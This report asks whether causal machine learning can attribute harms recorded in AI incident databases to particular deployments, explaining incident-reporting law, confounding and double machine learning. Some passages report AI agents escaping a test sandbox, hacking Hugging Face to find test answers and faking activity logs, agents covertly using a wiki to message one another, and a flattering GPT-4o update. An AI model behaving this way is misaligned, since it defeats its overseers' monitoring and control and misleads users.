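# Can causal machine learning attribute harms in AI incident records to particular deployments?

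## What do AI incident records contain, and what would attribution mean?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a lawyer files a motion with citations that a chatbot invented, or a fraudster clones a voice to talk a victim into a bank transfer. Several organisations collect such events in public databases, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI companies to report the most serious ones to the authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists uses for this information, including testing whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. Both uses require knowing how much harm a given system causes.

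Causal machine learning is a set of statistical methods, developed largely in econometrics, that might supply the answer. The methods use machine learning to adjust for many measured differences between people while still giving a valid estimate of a cause's effect. Here the cause would be a deployment, meaning a particular version of an AI system that a particular organisation puts to use for a particular population from a known date. One version of ChatGPT, open to adult subscribers in one country from a given day, would count as a deployment, but "ChatGPT" alone is too vague. Whether incident records can support such a specific estimate depends first on what people put into them.

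### The public databases

The best documented collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a source, and editors decide whether it describes a new event or adds to one already recorded. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of more than 750 incidents. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on public submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which its expert group launched in 2023 to crawl the web for media reports of incidents and classify them. Journalists therefore supply much of the source material in all three. Wei and Heim add that most of the AIID's top contributors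 come from civil society, with little support from industry or government.

The OECD, the AIID and AIAAIC define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The OECD requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, which excludes the near misses that the AIID includes. AIAAIC also includes potential harm, but it counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public".

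An AIID entry groups all the reports about one event under an "incident ID". Each report is a source document with its own title, author, date and text. For the incident ID, editors write a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and they tag the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties who suffered or nearly suffered harm, and the systems involved. Ten articles about one robotaxi collision would therefore be ten reports but one incident. Editors use the date of the harmful event if the sources establish it. Otherwise they use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, or, as a last resort, an article's publication date. These differences matter when comparing incidents in the months before and after a launch.

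Here, an incident record is a database entry that describes one event of alleged harm or near harm, based on one or more source reports. It has no field for the number of people who used the system, and editors name the product or model only when they know it. Incidents also vary in scale, from a single wrongful account suspension to a coordinated campaign with many targets. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem how to count one model's harm when it is spread over many people or deployments. They also note that the AIID hosts several schemes for classifying incidents by harm or technical cause, and that no one has applied any of them to the whole database.

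### A causal judgement at the door

The second version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), issued in October, gives the AIID unusually explicit rules. Its main principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in a title until a company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding. They prefer primary documents such as court filings and recall notices, but one adequate source of any kind can be enough, even a first-hand social media post if nothing better exists.

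An event must also pass a "but-for" test to be included. The editor excludes an event if the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the sole cause, or even the main one. Atherton and McGregor warn that a tag naming a system does not mean the system was defective or that its developer broke the law.

Each entry in the database already reflects an editor's judgment about causation. Editors make this judgment one case at a time, often from press accounts, and need only find the causal link probable. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, concluded that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, and they propose ways to handle doubt about the cause, severity and extent of harm. An analyst who treats the entries as raw observations and looks for a causal effect in them is partly recovering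 the editors' opinions.

An event can pass the test because it would not have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system, even if the victim would have suffered the same loss anyway. If an ordinary telephone swindler would have taken the same money from the victim of the voice-cloning fraud a week later, the theft still passes, although the victim ends up equally poor with or without the technology. The database also has no place for harms that an AI system prevents, because there is no harmful event to submit.

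Other rules exclude material that a statistician would want. Routine outages and failures confined to benchmark tests are out of scope. A study that finds a pattern of harm across a population, without identifying individual events, is recorded as an "issue" rather than an incident. This is sensible for an archive of events, but it means the incident collection lacks the kind of evidence that compares people who used a system with people who did not.

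### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reporting could in principle fill some of these gaps, because companies hold the usage logs that journalists lack. The European Union's AI Act contains two such duties. Under Article 73, the provider of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for hiring or credit scoring, must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. Serious incidents are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days and a suspected causal link is enough. For disruption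 of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. These reports too depend on a prior causal judgement, made by the company whose product is under suspicion.

Article 73 will probably produce few incident reports for some time. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU product legislation.

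The second duty, in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, already applies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models with the widest reach, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Confidentiality rules cover these reports. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a dormant German wiki, but would not say when it arrived, according to the news site TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's AI agents had taken over the wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither the company's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

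California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The statute, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed, is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour,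 in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, which can't be used to trace a harm to a particular deployment.

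In the law's first summer, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents found a flaw in the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

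KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons why the incident fell outside the law, SB 53. The law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The first reason is sound for three of the four kinds of incident in the law. The second is weaker, because the law exempts only deception that an evaluation is designed to elicit. OpenAI had set out to elicit hacking, and according to Mission Local the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the deception clause applied, but would still have to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk. The Office took a broader position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

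The breach also did not involve deployed models under SB 53, which treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it. The company was testing these models internally. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but there was no group of users whose harms could be compared with those of non-users. Europe has a similar gap. The duties of Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an unreleased research model. OpenAI still notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

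New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same kinds of incidents will be reportable in both states. Developers will have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI lists the report's contents, which match California's: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither state's list includes the number of people who were using the model at the time.

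Federal reporting in the United States is mostly voluntary. The main exception is road traffic, where a federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes guidance from October 2026 under which developers can voluntarily report "control incidents" to three federal agencies. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaches its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Engineers may learn a good deal from these reports about how systems misbehave, but many of the incidents will involve no harm to attribute.

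### The same people, with and without the deployment

Even a complete incident database in which every allegation was true would list only what happened, whereas a causal claim is also about what would have happened without the deployment. Statisticians therefore assign each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what happens to a person if the deployment reaches them, and Y(0) is what happens to the same person over the same period if it does not. Each outcome is 1 if the person is harmed and 0 if not. The effect of the deployment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

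The effect is zero for a person who would come to harm either way, or who would be fine either way. It is +1 for a person who comes to harm only with the deployment, and −1 for a person whom the deployment protects. Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. When a user comes to harm, Y(1) is known to be 1, but an AIID editor who applies the but-for test has to guess Y(0).

Comparing groups can get around this difficulty. If two groups would have fared alike without the deployment, the outcomes of the group that didn't have it can stand in for what would have happened to the other group without it. To make the comparison, an analyst first needs to know the exposure, which is the contact with the deployment that gives harm the opportunity to occur. Exposure might be measured in conversations with a chatbot, miles in a robotaxi, or decisions by a program that screens benefit claims.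 An incident database records harms but not exposure, so an analyst who has only the database cannot tell whether ten collisions occurred in ten thousand miles, which would be alarming, or in a hundred million, which would be a remarkable safety record.

The relative risk is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. If 3 in 10,000 patients miss urgent treatment at clinics that use an AI scheduling tool, compared with 2 in 10,000 at other clinics, the relative risk is 1.5. By itself, the relative risk only describes a difference between the two groups of patients.

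That difference may come from a confounder rather than the deployment. A confounder is a factor that affects both who is exposed to a deployment and who comes to harm. For example, a hospital that installs an AI alarm in its intensive care unit first will find more deaths among the monitored patients than among the rest, even if the alarm has no effect, because the monitored patients were sicker to begin with.

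Counts of harm are also subject to selection in reporting, because whether a harm is recorded can depend on the system, the victim or the attention paid to them. Witnesses see a robotaxi knock down a cyclist and can often read the operator's name on the door, but a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring program may never learn that a program was involved. A harm's reporting probability is the chance that it appears in the record if it occurs. Aviation specialists have estimated this probability in at least one case. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. AIID entries include no such figure, and comparing the incident counts of two AI systems can mislead if their reporting probabilities differ.

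### Three questions under one word

People who ask whether a harm can be "attributed" to a deployment may be asking any of three questions. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product mostly needs the average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the population of interest, which causal machine learning is usually used to estimate. This is a net figure, so if a companion chatbot pushes as many users into a crisis as it helps out of one, its average effect is zero even though it has harmed some users.

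A health ministry drawing up a budget may care more about the share of all harm that is due to the deployment. This share is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without the deployment, divided by the harm that occurred. It depends on how many people use the system as well as on how dangerous the system is. Suppose a deployment doubles its users' risk of some injury, one person in a hundred uses it, and users start out with the same risk as everybody else. If the population would have had 100 injuries without the deployment, it now has 101, so the deployment accounts for about 1% of them despite a relative risk of 2. If everyone used it, there would be 200 injuries, and the share would be half.

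The remaining question, which courts usually face, is whether the deployment caused a particular person's harm. In the example with few users, two users are injured with the deployment and one would have been injured without it. Even if the deployment protected nobody, we cannot tell from the totals which of the two was injured because of it. Converting a relative risk into a probability of causation for a single claimant also requires further assumptions. The AIID's but-for test addresses this individual question. Its entries are provisional answers about single cases, and adding them up gives neither an average effect nor a share.

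## What besides the deployment could explain the recorded harms?

Users of a system can suffer more harm than non-users even if the system is harmless. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and another million people in the same country do not use it. Some people are vulnerable, perhaps because of an earlier mental illness, and 1% of them have a crisis each year. The rate among everyone else is 0.1%. The chatbot neither causes nor prevents crises, but 20% of its users are vulnerable, compared with 5% of non-users.

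| | Vulnerable people | Their crises | Other people | Their crises | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 2,000 | 800,000 | 800 | 2,800 |
| Non-users | 50,000 | 500 | 950,000 | 950 | 1,450 |

The relative risk is 2,800 divided by 1,450, or 1.93. An analyst who took this for the chatbot's effect would attribute 1,350 crises a year to the chatbot, almost half of those among its users, when it caused none. The confounder is vulnerability. If the analyst compares vulnerable users only with vulnerable non-users, the gap disappears, because 1% of each group has a crisis. Causal machine learning extends this comparison to many factors at once, but only to measured factors.

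Vulnerability can explain a relative risk of at most four. It is four times as common among users as among non-users, so even if only vulnerable people ever had crises, users would have them at four times the rate of non-users. A relative risk of 10 would require either a confounder spread much more unevenly between the two groups or a real effect.

A journalist investigating one of the 2,800 crises would find a person in distress and a long chat history. The journalist couldn't tell from either that the crisis would have happened anyway, so an AIID editor could reasonably but wrongly admit the case under the but-for test. The 1,450 crises among non-users would never reach the database, because they involve no AI system.

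### Who uses the system, and when they start

People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Someone who has lost a partner or can't get an appointment with a therapist has more reason than most to talk to one. Studies of users would need to measure how often this happens, but even a modest tendency would distort a comparison between users and non-users.

The harm may also come before the chatbot use. Suppose 145 of the non-users who had a crisis first opened the chatbot afterwards, and the analyst counts anyone who used it during the year as a user. Those 145 crises now count as crises among users, and the relative risk rises from 1.93 to 2.26 even though the chatbot caused none of them. To correct this, the analyst needs to know when each person first used the chatbot and when their trouble began. An AIID entry has only one date, which may be the date of a lawsuit. Even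 exact dates may not be enough if a person started using the chatbot during a slow decline.

Organisations that adopt AI differ from those that don't. A benefits office may buy a program to screen claims because it has a huge backlog, and an office that far behind will make mistakes with or without the software. The office may also cut staff in the same quarter, so the effects of the program and the cuts would appear at the same time.

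Confounding can hide a real harm as well as create the appearance of one. Well-funded hospitals may be the first to buy a new diagnostic tool, and their patients may do better than average even without it. If the proportions in the invented example are swapped, so that 5% of users and 20% of non-users are vulnerable, and the chatbot raises every user's risk by half, users have 2,175 crises and non-users have 2,800. The relative risk is 0.78, so a harmful product appears to protect people.

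Background trends can bias a comparison of the same people before and after a launch. If crises become 10% more common nationwide in the year the chatbot comes out, its users have 3,080 crises instead of 2,800, and an analyst using this comparison would wrongly attribute the extra 280 to the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users in the same year avoids this error if the trend affects both groups equally, but it reintroduces the difference in vulnerability between the groups.

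The obvious trend in incident databases is the growth of AI use, which produces more incidents even if each use is as safe as before. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counted 279 incidents added to the AIID since the start of 2025, out of more than 1,200 since the database opened in November 2020, and linked the surge to wider deployment. Hoffmann also points out that image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents involving pornographic images surged once "nudify" apps became easy to find. An analyst who looked for the cause in the latest image model could miss this change in availability.

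### Which system, and which version of it

Even if an analyst has dealt with all of this and is confident that chatbots as a group cause some harm, it is still hard to tell which one causes it. A person may use one chatbot at work and another at home. If the home chatbot causes all the harm, and users of the work chatbot are especially likely to use it too, the work chatbot will look harmful. With usage records for both, the analyst can look at people who use only one, but there may be very few of them.

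Harm is also hard to attribute when releases happen close together. If two companies launch models within the same fortnight and harm rises a month later, the dates alone can't show which launch contributed to the rise. They also can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a memory feature or price cut that the same company introduced on the same day.

A brand name can also cover several deployments. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering, although its name stayed the same. Even OpenAI, with full access to the model, only suspected that the cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

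A model's behaviour can change without retraining. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated exchanges. People who use a model through its programming interface may get no system prompt, as Ezell and colleagues note, so two groups can use the same model on the same day and see different behaviour.

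An analyst who studies a brand's average over a whole year can miss a short-lived fault in a deployment. Users in the invented example have about 54 crises a week. If a bad update doubled that number for one week, the yearly total would rise only from 2,800 to 2,854, and the relative risk from 1.93 to 1.97.

Sometimes the brand belongs to a company other than the deployer. Hoffmann gives the example of a customer service chatbot that OpenAI builds on GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. If the insurer's own data or instructions cause the harm, figures for GPT-5 as a whole will be of little use in explaining it.

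### When the user intends the harm

Misuse needs separate treatment because the user and the victim are usually different people. In a phishing attack, the attacker rather than the target chooses the AI system, and may have tried several first. If the most skilful attackers prefer a particular model, attacks that use it will succeed more often, even if the same attackers would have done just as well with another model.

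Hoffmann writes that outside observers generally can't identify the model underneath a system involved in harm, and that this makes it difficult even to tell the misuse of an ordinary model from a tool built to do damage. There are exceptions, such as when Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had misused ChatGPT. OpenAI can inspect ChatGPT accounts, but no company can see what an attacker does with an openly available model on a private machine.

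Even when the model is known, its effect depends on what the attackers would have used instead. For example, attackers with access to model A might break into 100 companies in a month. Without A, they would have switched to other models and broken into 95. With no AI at all, they would have broken into 40. The effect of A is then 60 break-ins compared with no AI, but only 5 compared with the other models.

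A regulator who can withdraw A but not its rivals needs the smaller number, while a government that wants to know how AI has affected cybercrime needs the larger one. If ten models were interchangeable, removing any one would change nothing, so each would have an effect of zero compared with the next-best tool, even though the ten together accounted for all 60 break-ins. An AIID editor who applies the but-for test to a cyberattack must also choose whether "without the AI system" means without that model or without any model, and the choice could change the answer.

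There is some evidence that attackers can substitute one model for another. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that older, freely available models such as DeepSeek work well enough for many attackers when combined with a good "harness", the software that guides a model's actions and manages its memory. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, recounts one of Loui's cases, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without saying how to look for one. After 90 minutes, the AI agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries.

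If an older model can do this, withdrawing any one newer model may prevent few such attacks. But these are cases one company happened to observe, and harder targets may well require a stronger model.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A surge in hacking in the autumn of 2026 raised most of these problems at once. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November post by three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dated a rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the officials mainly blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that security testers developed to probe their clients' systems. Criminals now combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

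The daily rate of reports of unauthorised access in Japan rose about fivefold between September and early October. Companies there must report a breach of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) counts fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September. These counts leave out financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* says that AI is "thought" to have helped in many of the breaches, but gives no number of confirmed cases.

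Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that investigate hacks, make technology or sell insurance. Most reported sharp increases in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%, but two security firms, Sophos and Huntress, had no more incidents than a year earlier. Some companies compared October with the previous October and others with the rest of 2026, and some counted requests for help instead of incidents. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. A victim who can't find help may call several firms, so requests can rise faster than attacks.

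Even the start date of the surge is unclear. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen attacks rise as fast as software makers were issuing patches. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still observed no such rise. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September, while the Japanese figures had been climbing since July. A model released at any time from early summer to October could therefore seem to fit the timing.

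Before blaming one model for the surge, an investigator would have to rule out at least the following:

- A few large attacks may have produced many of the reports. On 13 November one attack on KARTE, an information service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would outnumber all 2,094 reports that the Commission received from 1 April to 16 October. The AIID can also count an attack twice, since Atherton and McGregor let editors record a campaign and its component attacks as separate incidents.
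- Attacks were already increasing. The security firm Rapid7 had 41% more incidents in October than a year before, but described "a year-long climb" and saw no increase in severe cases.
- Better harnesses may have made old models more dangerous. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework and listed five others. If attackers acquired these in September, attacks could have risen with no new model at all.
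- Other models may have done the same work. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* describes concern that hackers were using Chinese-developed AI. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers a broader explanation, that AI removed the language barrier that had made Japanese companies difficult targets. Any model that writes good Japanese could do that.
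- Defenders' use of AI may have contributed. Software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a month. A published patch can show attackers where to look on machines whose owners have not installed it. Johnson adds that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to be part of the cause of some recent outages.
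- Companies may have detected or reported more of the breaches that occurred, a problem of selection in reporting.

Weak security helps to explain why so many attacks succeeded, but it can't by itself explain the fivefold jump in October. The NCSC says that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The weaknesses that attackers exploited had been there for years, however, so something else must have changed. Cheaper, faster attacks with AI are a plausible candidate.

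The evidence for any particular model is much weaker. The Artex framework was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, but that does not show which model it was running. To find out, investigators would need a provider's logs or files from the attackers' machines. They would then have to estimate how many of the same break-ins the attackers could have carried out with another model.

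## How does causal machine learning adjust for confounders?

In the invented example, the analyst can easily compare users with equally vulnerable non-users, because vulnerability is a single yes-or-no factor. With 30 such factors there are more than a billion possible combinations, so most users would have no exact counterpart among the non-users. Traditional regression handles this by assuming a formula, for instance that each year of age adds the same amount of risk. If the formula is wrong, some of the confounding stays in the estimate. Causal machine learning estimates the relationship from the data instead of assuming its form.

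The best-known version is double machine learning (DML), which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). Their leading example is the partially linear model, which has two equations:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Here Y is the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), D is the exposure (1 for a user, 0 for a non-user) and X stands for all the measured confounders. g(X) is the part of a person's risk that comes from the confounders, and m(X) is the chance that someone with those characteristics uses the chatbot. U and V are the variation that X does not predict. The analyst wants to estimate θ, the effect of the chatbot. The model is partially linear because the exposure adds θ to the risk, while g and m can have any shape.

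DML estimates θ in four steps:

1. Predict exposure from the confounders. In the example, 200,000 of the 250,000 vulnerable people use the chatbot, so the prediction for a vulnerable person is 0.8. For everyone else it is 800,000 out of 1,750,000, or about 0.46.
2. Predict the outcome from the confounders, ignoring exposure. This gives 0.01 for vulnerable people and 0.001 for others.
3. Subtract each prediction from what actually happened. A vulnerable user has an exposure residual of 0.2 and a vulnerable non-user has one of −0.8. A vulnerable person who has a crisis has an outcome residual of 0.99.
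4. Regress the outcome residuals on the exposure residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

The slope is positive if people who use the chatbot more than their characteristics predict also have more crises than predicted. In the example, they don't. Exactly 1% of vulnerable users have a crisis, as predicted, so their outcome residuals average zero. The residuals also average zero in each of the other three groups, so the slope is zero and the relative risk falls from 1.93 to 1.

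Economists have long known that, with ordinary linear regression, this procedure gives exactly the same answer as putting all the controls into one equation. DML lets the analyst make the two predictions with almost any machine learning method. Common choices are the lasso (a linear regression that drops weak predictors), random forests and boosted trees (which both combine many decision trees), and neural networks.

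### Why one good prediction is not enough

Training a single model to predict crises from chatbot use and all the other variables can give a biased estimate of the chatbot's contribution, though it would seem simpler. Machine learning methods deliberately shrink the patterns they find to avoid fitting noise. This "regularisation" improves predictions, but it also leaves some of the confounding in place, which can then be counted as part of the chatbot's effect.

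Vulnerable people in the example have 9 more crises per 1,000 than others. Suppose a regularised model estimates this difference as only 6 per 1,000. Vulnerable people make up 20% of users and 5% of non-users, so the unadjusted 3 per 1,000 still produces a gap of 0.45 crises per 1,000 between the two groups. The analyst would wrongly attribute 450 crises a year to the harmless chatbot.

If the analyst uses DML and both predictions miss a third of the pattern, the false effect is only 157 crises. The error depends on the product of the two prediction errors, which is a third of a third, or a ninth. If each prediction missed only a tenth of the pattern, the single model would still produce 135 false crises, but DML would produce 14. Small errors in the predictions have almost no effect on the DML estimate, a property statisticians call Neyman orthogonality.

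A flexible model can also make the opposite mistake and fit random noise. Given enough detail about each person, it could memorise who had a crisis and reproduce every outcome. All the outcome residuals would then be zero, and even a dangerous chatbot would appear harmless. DML avoids this through cross-fitting. The analyst randomly splits the people into, for example, five groups, trains the models on four and makes predictions for the fifth, then repeats this until every group has predictions. No one's own outcome is used to predict that outcome, and everyone is still included in the analysis.

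*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how much cross-fitting matters. The simulation had 200 instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing exposure. Only six were informative, and the true effect of exposure was zero. Boosted trees without cross-fitting gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 repetitions contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained the true value.

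### What the theorem guarantees

Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, DML estimates are approximately unbiased and normally distributed around the true effect. The estimates' error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. The analyst can calculate confidence intervals as if g and m were known exactly.

The main statistical condition is that the predictions improve fast enough as the data grow. It is sufficient for both prediction errors to shrink faster than n<sup>−1/4</sup>, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, n<sup>−1/4</sup> is 0.1, while 1/√n, the rate for the final estimate, is 0.01, so the predictions can be much less accurate than the final estimate. But Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method reaches the n<sup>−1/4</sup> rate for a complicated function of many variables unless the function has some simplifying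 structure, and that random forests with typical default settings may not reach it.

The guarantee also applies only to large samples, and the harms in incident databases are often rare. A random sample of 10,000 people from the example would contain about 21 crises. The margin of error on the difference between users and non-users would be about 1.8 crises per 1,000, larger than the unadjusted gap of 1.35. In *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that DML with a neural network remained biased on a standard partly simulated dataset, where the true effect is known. They attribute the bias to imprecise predictions, which are common when data are limited or there are many variables.

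The choice of learner can change whether an estimated effect is positive or negative. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to estimate how the pay offered for a task affects the time it takes to fill. They applied 12 learners to the same 258,352 postings. The estimated effect of a 1% increase in pay ranged from a 3.9% decrease in that time to a 2.1% increase.

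Cross-fitting helps to choose among these estimates because it tests how well each learner predicts data it was not trained on. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85% of the variation in time and 74% of the variation in pay, and their estimates of the effect were between −0.04% and −0.06%. The neural networks that produced the two extreme estimates explained less than 2% of the variation in time. A weighted combination of all 12 learners gave an estimate of −0.054%, with a standard error of 0.020.

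Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, reviewed 36 applications of DML and found that 27 used only one learner, so those studies would not have revealed such a disagreement. The lasso and random forests were the most popular learners. In the paper's simulations, boosted trees did well in a wide range of settings, but the lasso gave biased results when the confounding was nonlinear, unless the analyst had transformed the variables by hand.

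These adjustments don't help if the causal assumptions are wrong. Unconfoundedness means that, among people alike on the measured factors, exposure is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Overlap means that every kind of person in the data had some chance of being exposed and some chance of not being exposed. Xiang and colleagues also list the assumptions that one person's exposure does not affect another's outcome and that the exposure has no hidden versions. AI deployments can easily violate these last two. A fraudster's use of a voice-cloning tool harms someone else, and anyone who used GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update that made it more flattering had two different exposures under one name.

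### Yes-or-no exposures and unequal effects

The partially linear model uses the same effect, θ, for everyone. Suppose instead that the chatbot doubles vulnerable people's risk from 1% to 2% and doesn't change anyone else's. One person in eight is vulnerable, so the average effect over the whole population is 1.25 extra crises per 1,000 people, but regressing residual on residual gives only 0.84.

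Lal and Chou (2025) explain in *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* that the regression gives most weight to people whose exposure is hardest to predict. In the example, 80% of vulnerable people use the chatbot, so their exposure is fairly predictable and they count for less than their share of the population. An investigator who wants to know how much harm the chatbot has already done may need the average effect among users, even if the population average is correct. One user in five is vulnerable, so the average effect among users is 2 per 1,000, or 2,000 crises a year.

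A similar problem arises when exposure is an amount, such as conversations per week, and each additional conversation changes risk less than the last. The regression gives the most weight to heavy users, whose risk changes least with one more conversation. In a simulation with these features by Lal and Chou, the regression gave 0.25 when the true average effect of a small increase was 0.365. More data did not correct this, because the regression was estimating a different quantity.

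For a yes-or-no exposure, analysts can avoid the problem with a doubly robust estimator, which is DML with a different formula. The analyst predicts two risks for each person, ℓ(1,X) with the chatbot and ℓ(0,X) without it, and then corrects the difference using the prediction errors:

effect = average of [ℓ(1,X) − ℓ(0,X) + D(Y − ℓ(1,X))/m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − ℓ(0,X))/(1 − m(X))]

The divisions give extra weight to people whose exposure status was unlikely. Only one in five vulnerable people is a non-user, so each vulnerable non-user counts as five vulnerable people.

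The correction can fix the estimate when the outcome model is wrong. In the harmless chatbot example, an outcome model that ignores vulnerability predicts 2.8 crises per 1,000 for anyone who uses the chatbot and 1.45 for anyone who doesn't, which is the original false effect. If the exposure model is right, the weighted errors lower the first figure by 0.675 and raise the second by the same amount, so both become 2.125 and the relative risk is 1. If the outcome model is right and the exposure model is wrong, the errors average zero within each group, so there is nothing to correct. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right, though the estimate may be wrong if both are.

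The same formula shows why overlap matters. If only 500 of the 250,000 vulnerable people did not use the chatbot, each non-user would stand for 500 people, and the estimate would depend on about five crises among those non-users. If all 250,000 used it, the formula would divide by zero.

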